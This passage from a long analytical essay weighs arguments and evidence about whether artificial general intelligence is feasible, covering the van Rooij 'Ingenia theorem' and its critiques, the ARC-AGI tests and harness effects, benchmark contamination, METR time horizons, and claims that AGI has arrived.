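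Simon also doubts that computers lack the properties Landgrebe and Smith list. A neural network's weights keep changing during training and can get stuck in one of many final arrangements, which makes the process non-ergodic. Small differences early in training may also have large effects later. Landgrebe and Smith classify a trained network as a logic system because it is a fixed algorithm. That description fits a network whose weights stay the same after training, but it is less clear that it fits one that keeps learning.

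### Uses that nobody can list in advance

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reached a similar conclusion from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they argue that general intelligence depends on finding new *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to a creature with goals.

A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its other uses depend on what else is available and what the person wants, and they can't be deduced from the known ones, so nobody can list them all in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman infer that algorithms cannot deal with these uses, since in their view an algorithm works only with possibilities that somebody has defined beforehand. They conclude that AGI is out of reach for AI research that relies on algorithms,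 because algorithms, unlike organisms, cannot discover new affordances.

They are probably right that no complete list exists, but a program may not need one. Chess programs play without a list of all possible positions. A robot that represented a screwdriver as a thin, stiff piece of steel could look for something to hold a door open and choose the screwdriver, even if no programmer had thought of that use.

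Algorithms have also found solutions that their designers did not foresee. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip that could tell two tones apart. The circuit relied on a few parts that were not wired to the rest, apparently through physical effects that Thompson had not planned to use.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that Thompson chose the goal, and that the robot would likewise be searching among properties its designers had chosen. An organism's goals, by contrast, arise from its need to keep itself alive, and this need determines what counts as an opportunity for it. Dreyfus made a similar point about human needs.

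It is a real difference between organisms and present machines, but it matters less for a machine that works on other people's problems. An engineer asked to design a cheaper pump did not choose that goal, but may still find a new use for a material. As for the properties, a robot's cameras and motors handle a fixed range of signals, but so do human eyes and muscles, and people have made all their inventions with those. Researchers can test whether a program can form useful new concepts from such signals by giving it a goal and objects whose uses nobody has described.

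## The claimed proof that learning human-level cognition is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith called AGI mathematically impossible but had no theorem to show it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive and computer scientists, claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They conclude that learning human-level cognition from data is *intractable*, meaning that a computer could do it in principle, but the computing resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic machine.

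They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, or at least grant this for the sake of the proof. So they allow that some program behaves as people do, and deny only that anyone could find it by training a machine on human data. They think whatever engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks like a mind but isn't one.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a machine that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They reason that if the task is intractable even then, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who train on messy text from the internet.

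They represent situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s, and call the engineer's task *AI-by-Learning*. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, described in at most *n* digits |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviours that a person might show in situation *s* |
| *D* | The probability distribution from which the examples come, each a situation paired with a behaviour |
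| *A* | The trained algorithm; *A*(*s*) is what it does in situation *s* |
| *K* | The greatest length allowed for the program that encodes *A* |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which *A* must beat chance |
| δ(*n*) | The probability with which training must succeed |

Ingenia has to find a program no longer than *K* for which, with probability at least δ(*n*),

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

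The left side is the probability that the machine does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random. The fraction is the probability of doing so by chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, a random choice is suitable 1 per cent of the time, and a machine whose behaviour was suitable 2 per cent of the time would beat chance by one percentage point.

The margin ε(*n*) and the probability δ(*n*) may both shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*. With *d* = 2 and situations of 100 digits, each could be as low as one in 10,000. Ingenia can therefore succeed with a method that hardly ever works and a machine that is barely better than random. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the standard this low so that a proof of intractability would also cover anything more ambitious.

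### Borrowing the difficulty of another problem

The proof is a *reduction*, which transfers the known difficulty of one problem to another. For example, a machine that squared numbers instantly could also be used to multiply, because *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²)/2. To multiply 7 by 5, you would use the machine to get 12² = 144, 7² = 49 and 5² = 25, then take half of 144 − 49 − 25, which is 35. So if mathematicians had proved that no machine can multiply quickly, they would also have proved that no machine can square quickly.

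Van Rooij and colleagues base their intractability claim on the difficulty of a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string of *n* digits and an answer, 0 or 1. The problem comes with a guarantee that either an efficient program of length *k* or less predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true.

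Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the pairs as if they were situations and human behaviours, with *K* equal to *k*.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

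If no short program beats chance, the programs the method produces will pass the test only by rare flukes. If a perfect short program exists, the method must sometimes produce one that passes. Even if each run had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of 500 runs all failing would be less than 1 per cent. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues take it as established that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, so they conclude that AI-by-Learning has none either. They call this the *Ingenia theorem*.

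### What the borrowed difficulty rests on

The result about Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which proves that a problem of this kind is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a timetable or a sudoku. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think solving them all quickly is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Hirahara's reduction uses randomness, so the conclusion also requires that fast algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP even when they use randomness. This assumption is standard, and relying on it is only a minor weakness.

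The limit on the program's length is a greater restriction. In Hirahara's "perfect" case, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Suppose 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0. Changing 110 to 111 changes the answer, so the third position counts. Since 011 gives 1, the second position does not count, and since 110 gives 1, the first position does. The same kind of reasoning, called Gaussian elimination, quickly finds a rule that fits even if there are thousands of positions. Finding such a rule is easy, as Hirahara notes, but deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job is NP-hard.

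A rule of this kind takes about *n* digits to write down, one for each position. Hirahara's hard cases must therefore be those in which the program has to be shorter than the situations it deals with. Real networks are far larger than the inputs they read. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 85 million weights per token.

A defender could repair this by giving up the claim of NP-hardness. According to Hirahara, nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard if the learner may answer with any efficient program, but the assumptions behind modern cryptography do imply that such learning is hard. The theorem would then rest on a different but also widely believed assumption. The length limit would no longer matter, but the theorem would still have a problem with the data.

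### Arbitrary data and human data

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the proof treats the distribution of human behaviour as if it could be any distribution. The reduction gives Ingenia's method pairs that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". But Ingenia only needed a method that learns from human behaviour, and such a method might fail on everything else. Similarly, a machine that could square only numbers ending in 5 would not help multiply 15 by 25, because the formula requires the square of 40.

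A small example shows how much depends on the data. Here are two rules for the numbers from 1 to 8:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it greater than 4? (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First binary digit of its hash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hash comes from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic procedure that scrambles any text into 256 binary digits. Most people who saw only the upper row of answers would correctly predict a 1 for the number 9. The lower row continues with a 0, but nothing in the earlier answers suggests that.

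A learner who guessed that the rule uses SHA-256 could run SHA-256 itself. To prevent that, somebody could mix a secret key of 128 binary digits into each number before scrambling it. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take around 10^19 years. Yet a short program that contains the key gives every answer instantly. As far as anyone knows, no fast method can learn this rule from examples.

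There is almost certainly no method that can learn whatever a short, efficient program does, because it would have to learn keyed hashes too. So it is wrong to call AGI inevitable on the grounds that a good enough network can learn anything. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People usually respond to similar situations in similar ways, and they talk in sentences that follow a grammar. The dispute is over whether a machine can learn enough of this structure. The theorem would hold either way, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

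Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Every step still holds if photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours. It would follow that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories, although networks have done this well since 2012. Nor could a computer learn to tell bright images from dark ones. A program can average the pixels of an image of any size, so the brightness example stands even if a defender objects that ImageNet's photographs are small and that the theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow.

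Part of the confusion comes from the word "intractable". If a problem is NP-hard, then on the usual assumption no fast method solves every instance of it, including the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how computer scientists came to accept NP-hardness as a sign that a problem is intractable "in the general case". Particular instances can still be manageable. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a program for an NP-hard logic problem to show that every red and blue colouring of the whole numbers up to 7,825 contains some *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². There are about 10^2355 colourings, but the program exploited the structure of the problem and finished in about two days on a supercomputer. Human behaviour is also a single instance, and worst-case hardness does not show whether that instance is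 easy or hard.

The definition of success makes the gap even clearer. People can say "I don't know" in almost any conversation, so a program that always gave that reply would usually be doing something a person might do. Nobody would need data to write such a program, and it would beat chance by an enormous margin.

### Three obstacles to a repair

One of the three barriers Guerzhoy sees to repairing the proof is the need for an exact definition of "human-like". If the definition is too loose, trivial programs satisfy it, such as one that always says "I don't know". If it demands exact imitation, even people fail it, because no two behave the same way. Similarity to humans may also be the wrong standard for AGI, since a machine can play chess superbly without playing like a person.

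Another barrier is inductive bias, the built-in preferences that made Dreyfus doubt that networks would generalize as people do. In the upper row of the example, the eight answers are consistent with either 0 or 1 coming next. If every possible rule were equally likely, half of the rules that fit would give 0 and half would give 1, so no learner could beat chance. When a learner succeeds, it is because its bias suits its data. Many image networks, for instance, use the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears.

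An impossibility proof that leaves out these preferences shows only that no single learner works well on all data. To rule out AGI, it would have to show that no preferences engineers could find would work for learning human behaviour. Any such proof also has to account for children, who learn that behaviour from far fewer examples than a language model gets. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children inherit the right preferences from evolution, whereas engineers have to search for them. That is a reasonable worry, but the theorem does not show how hard the search would be.

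A defender might also try to prove that some part of human behaviour is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy points out that somebody would still have to define this part. It is easy to find an intractable part that doesn't help the defender. For example, a person with a secret key can compute keyed hashes by hand, and no machine could learn to predict the results from examples. No other person could either, so the machine's failure would not count against AGI. The defender needs something that people do master and that every feasible learning machine must fail at.

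Guerzhoy's reply removes the proof as a reason to doubt AGI, but it gives no reason to expect AGI. He admits that he has not shown learning to be tractable. Networks may need far more data than people could ever collect, or they may keep missing some important kind of structure.

### Success above chance, and the 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and colleagues think the behaviour of existing systems supports their claim. They write that these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite studies in which an apparently human ability disappeared under stricter testing, as BERT's apparent skill with arguments did.

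Such failures show that a system falls short of people, but the theorem only requires a system to do slightly better than chance. There are about 4 × 10^28 ways to fill a 20-character reply with letters and spaces. Even if a billion of them suited a given question, a random string would be suitable only about once in 4 × 10^19 attempts. Chatbots do far better than that on questions nobody has asked before. The theorem can be defended only because it concerns the limit as situations get longer and longer, which means that it makes no prediction about systems that deal with situations of any particular length, including those that engineers will build in the next few decades.

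In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result more strongly in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, for psychologists who use AI systems instead of human participants. They wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij saying that AI systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however much companies spend on training.

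The restatement does not answer Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but the proof does not support the distinction. The task in Perfect-vs-Chance is to give yes-or-no answers to strings of digits, and few tasks are more circumscribed. If the proof worked for human behaviour as a whole, it would work just as well for labelling photographs.

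Their 2024 argument against building a mind piece by piece has the same weakness. They reason that if engineers could feasibly model each human capacity and join the models together, they could feasibly model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the theorem applying to human beings.

### What a successful proof would have to show

A proof that AGI is out of reach for machine learning would have to begin with tasks that people can do and a standard of performance that people meet. It would then have to identify a property of those tasks, give evidence that they have it, and prove that every learner needs impractical amounts of data or computation for tasks with that property. The proof would have to establish how much data or computation is needed for problems of the size people actually deal with, and for programs with trillions of weights,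 not just how the requirements grow as problems become arbitrarily large.

It would also have to cover more ways of learning than Ingenia's. In AI-by-Learning, Ingenia learns about the target only from samples of human behaviour. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models also learn from the results of running code. A machine might gain some of its abilities in these ways even if learning them from human behaviour were intractable.

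Complexity theorists do not yet have the tools for such a proof. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that learning problems are by nature about the average case, because the learner's data come from a probability distribution, so it is hard to derive their difficulty from worst-case assumptions such as NP-hardness. No one has ruled out that some NP problems are hard in the worst case but every NP problem is easy on average. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called this hypothetical world Heuristica. Hirahara observes that a somewhat stronger version of his own theorem would rule it out. Even then, somebody would have to prove that the things people learn to do are among the hard cases.

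## The ARC-AGI tests and what progress in machine learning shows

No theorem settles whether machines can learn what people learn, so the remaining evidence has to come from what machines do. Choosing a test is difficult because a program that answers exam questions well may have already seen the answers, and one that plays superb chess may be able to do nothing else. François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, proposed a way around these problems in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* and published a set of puzzles with it.

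### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thought skill by itself was poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with built-in knowledge or with practice. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the one that needed ten games is more intelligent. Roughly, Chollet's measure is an average, over many tasks, of

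generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is the practice it has had. Generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from anything it practiced. The full definition states all three in terms of the lengths of computer programs, which makes it exact but nearly impossible to calculate for a real system.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the first grids are black with tangled green lines. In the second grids, every black cell enclosed by the green lines has turned yellow, while cells inside a loop with a gap stay black.

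Most people see this at once, using only the idea of inside and outside. The puzzles rely on such *core knowledge*, which also includes the idea that objects persist and move as wholes. No puzzle uses words or facts about the world. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, explains the design in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help, and three or four examples are too few for a program that needs thousands to learn a rule.

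### How the first two versions fell

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were easy for people, who spent an average of about 30 seconds on each. In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did badly too, and making them larger hardly helped.

Two new methods changed this in 2024. In *test-time training*, a network keeps adjusting its weights while it works on a puzzle, using that puzzle's own examples. This raised the best competition score to 53.5 per cent. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a long series of steps before they answer. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 87.5 per cent that December using an enormous amount of computing.

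The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols that the test-taker must interpret. People take about five minutes per puzzle, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people. Leading models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025. By the end of that year's competition, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system that the company Poetiq built on a Google model. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5 per cent.

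These scores are less impressive than they look, because the foundation now believes that developers' models overfitted both versions, intentionally or not. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train the model on them. After millions of such puzzles, few real ones are unfamiliar to the model. The foundation found a clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model wrote "Green (3)", which matches the colour for 3 in ARC's code.

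The 2025 competition also shows that a team can gain by preparing for the format. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that the winning team scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 under tight limits on computing, ahead of the runner-up's 16.5 per cent. The winners used a small network and trained it partly on artificial puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided letters, pictures of familiar things and conventions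 such as green for "go".

The score depends on how few actions the machine needs compared with people. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the machine takes, the machine gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap just above 1. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, it scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

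A score therefore reflects how far a machine gets in each game and how many actions it takes, rather than the share of games it wins. A machine that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25 per cent. One that matched people on the first three levels of every game and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40 per cent.

The foundation's statement that people solve 100 per cent of the games is true of people as a group, but an average person would do much worse. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

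When the test came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, the highest of any leading model. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent.

### Two harnesses, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness* and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that sets its memory, its tools and the form in which it receives the game.

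ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. After each move, it keeps the model's visible reply, including any notes, and discards its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to figure out the game afresh on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

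The Provider Adapter harness allows a company's model to use memory features of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results under both harnesses on 55 games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

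Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase for models released in the same year.

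The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. The adapter contains no information about how any game works, though some other harnesses do. Researchers who had studied three of the public games wrote one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different one. The foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people made.

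With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that machines which solved the games would still need much more exploration than people. This prediction was wrong, and its timing means that Astra's supporters did not pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

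Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's definition, though. The count starts with the first frame of the game and leaves out everything the model learned in training, which belongs under priors and experience. Joscha Bach's complaint that an intelligent system should not need the whole internet is about this training. People also bring a childhood and hundreds of millions of years of evolution to the test, and nobody knows how to measure those on the same scale as a training run. Costs are easier to compare. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

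### How far the result should move a sceptic

Suppose a sceptic is 80 per cent confident, or gives odds of 4 to 1, that systems of this kind cannot handle unfamiliar tasks. If Astra's result was ten times more likely if they can than if they cannot, the odds fall to 4 to 10, or 29 per cent.

Tuning a model to the test could make the result much weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that systems able to handle unfamiliar tasks had a 60 per cent chance of doing this well by September 2026, and other systems had a 6 per cent chance. That gives the ratio of ten. But a developer might have trained its model on a huge number of games that imitate the test. If this raised the 6 per cent chance to 30 per cent, the ratio would be only two. The odds would become 4 to 2, and the sceptic would still be 67 per cent confident.

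Nobody outside OpenAI can say which figure is closer, because the company does not publish its training data. As a precaution, the foundation made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and built them around largely different mechanics. It also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. But companies had almost six months to study the format, and OpenAI had published its own analysis of the test in July. The foundation also has to send the private games through a company's servers to test its model, which carries a small risk of a leak.

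Astra's notes make simple recall an unlikely explanation. It invented a shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In a separate trial where it could write code, it built a program to navigate the maze game, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened next. A model might have learned this general procedure from imitation games, but it still had to work out each game's rules. A likelihood ratio of about four seems reasonable, which would leave the sceptic at even odds.

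The ARC-AGI-2 result is not independent evidence, because if heavy training on tasks like those in the tests explains one of the two rises in scores, it probably explains much of the other. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would therefore count the same evidence twice.

The near-zero scores at each launch are also only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because the designers look for tasks that people find easy and current machines find hard. How long the scores stay low is more informative. They stayed low for about five years on ARC-AGI-1, a little over one year on ARC-AGI-2, and six months on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines.

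### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Landgrebe and Smith use it to argue that rising test scores are poor evidence of general ability.

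One of their examples is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise the published score through luck alone. If ten versions are equally good and each measured rating is typically off by 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high.

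Contamination is harder to detect. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real bugs in public software by running the software's own tests on the result. Its most popular version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that people have checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on this version. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models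 from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Memorized solutions inflate a model's score, and faulty tests lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 per cent, not much more than the scores near 80 per cent reported for leading models.

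Landgrebe and Smith contrast those scores with results on SWE-bench Pro, a version designed to resist contamination. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on it at its release in 2025, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. OpenAI reports that the score had risen to 80.3 per cent eight months later, so the low figure is weak evidence of what later models can do.

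The high figure is not much more reliable, because OpenAI also judges about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks to be broken. If all of those rejected correct solutions, no model could legitimately score more than about 70 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent therefore means either that some of the broken tasks do not reject correct solutions, or that the model had information about what their tests required.

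Landgrebe and Smith conclude, fairly, that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on tests whose material is new, constantly renewed and hard to optimize for. ARC-AGI-3 meets at least part of that description, since its private games were new to the models, but Landgrebe and Smith cite no ARC result. If Astra's score holds up on new games that OpenAI could not have prepared for, it will count against their prediction.

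### Longer tasks and open-ended research

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no maximum score. Skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to 1, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance on a three-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on one that takes 48 hours.

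METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A later correction lowered some of the recent figures by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the rise. The rise is also less likely than progress on ARC's puzzles to come from tuning to a single format, because the tasks vary and the rise has continued through several generations of models from different companies.

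A model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in a day and a half at work. The test tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that a program can score, whereas much real work depends on colleagues, unwritten requirements and a sense of when something is good enough. The model also fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept. METR is also running out of long tasks. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

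Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work closer to a researcher's actual job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The models could not have memorized the answers, because the papers were not public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on only one of the questions, did no better.

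Two cases are very few, and authors may be too critical of other people's answers to their own research questions, but the result fits a pattern. The agents succeeded at the part of the job that a computer can check by running the code, and failed at the part that required judgment about what was worth finding out. Dreyfus described a similar difficulty when he complained that programs relied on people to tell them what was essential.

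### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to announcing AGI at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may look back in a couple of years and date AGI's creation to about this time, and that "I think it might be about this model." He was guessing how people will later see this period, and his claim was more cautious than many of the headlines about it.

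ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But ARC Prize also wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and that it had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and behave the same way every time, unlike starting a business or looking after a sick relative.

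Others had declared AGI long before Astra. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They think it unfair to demand that a machine be good at everything, since no person is. The comment drew critical replies. Its argument depends largely on whether a gap in a machine's abilities is like a gap in a person's. A lawyer who cannot repair a car could usually have learned to. If a model still cannot do a task however much anyone explains it, that is a better reason to deny that the model is general.

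Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models. According to Musser, he thinks learning language may bring general ability with it, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People differ in this respect, since brain damage can take away their speech but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. His argument explains why training on text could produce such a wide range of abilities, but it doesn't establish whether that range includes everything people can do.

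If AGI means a system that can do "about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do", the claim that it has arrived is premature. Nobody has shown a model doing the open-ended parts of research, management or teaching as reliably as competent people do. OpenAI's own definition concerns economically valuable work, and a score on unfamiliar games is very weak evidence of whether Astra meets it.

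### Feasible, and feasible with present methods

A test result can change a reader's confidence that present methods will produce AGI much more than it changes their confidence that AGI is feasible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader divides 100 per cent among three possibilities as in the table below. A new test then produces either a success, which is twice as likely if present methods suffice as on either of the other views, or a failure, which is half as likely if present methods suffice.

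| Possibility | Before | After the success | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| AGI is feasible, but only with other methods | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| AGI is not feasible | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The failure lowers the probability that present methods suffice by 17 points, but it lowers the probability that AGI is feasible at all by only 10, from 70 to 60 per cent. The difference is smaller because some of the lost probability moves to other methods. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are a stronger reason to doubt that more of the same training will produce a good researcher than to doubt that any machine could be one.

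The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. Astra's success a few months later casts doubt on the first condition, unless OpenAI had trained it on very similar games. It does not cast doubt on the second, because a game shows the player when a level is complete. Proofs checked by Lean and software that passes its tests do not cast doubt on it either, because they too come with a check.

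If the objection is right, models should keep improving quickly at work that a program can score and slowly at everything else, even as developers spend more on training. A model that learned an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary practice, with only the vague, delayed feedback that people get, would be strong evidence against the objection. If no such model appears, AGI will need a different way of learning. Researchers looking for one will start with computers that can already work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

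## Expert forecasts and how probable a possibility must be to matter

Most people cannot check a proof about learning or inspect the private games in a test, so they reasonably want to know what experts think. Several organizations have asked AI researchers about AGI, but they asked different questions, and the wording affects the answers a good deal.

### What researchers say

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published the best-known result in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches, for instance with more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to AAAI (2025), the survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics and about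 a fifth in corporate research. The 76 per cent is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning, and only 31 per cent chose AI with a body.

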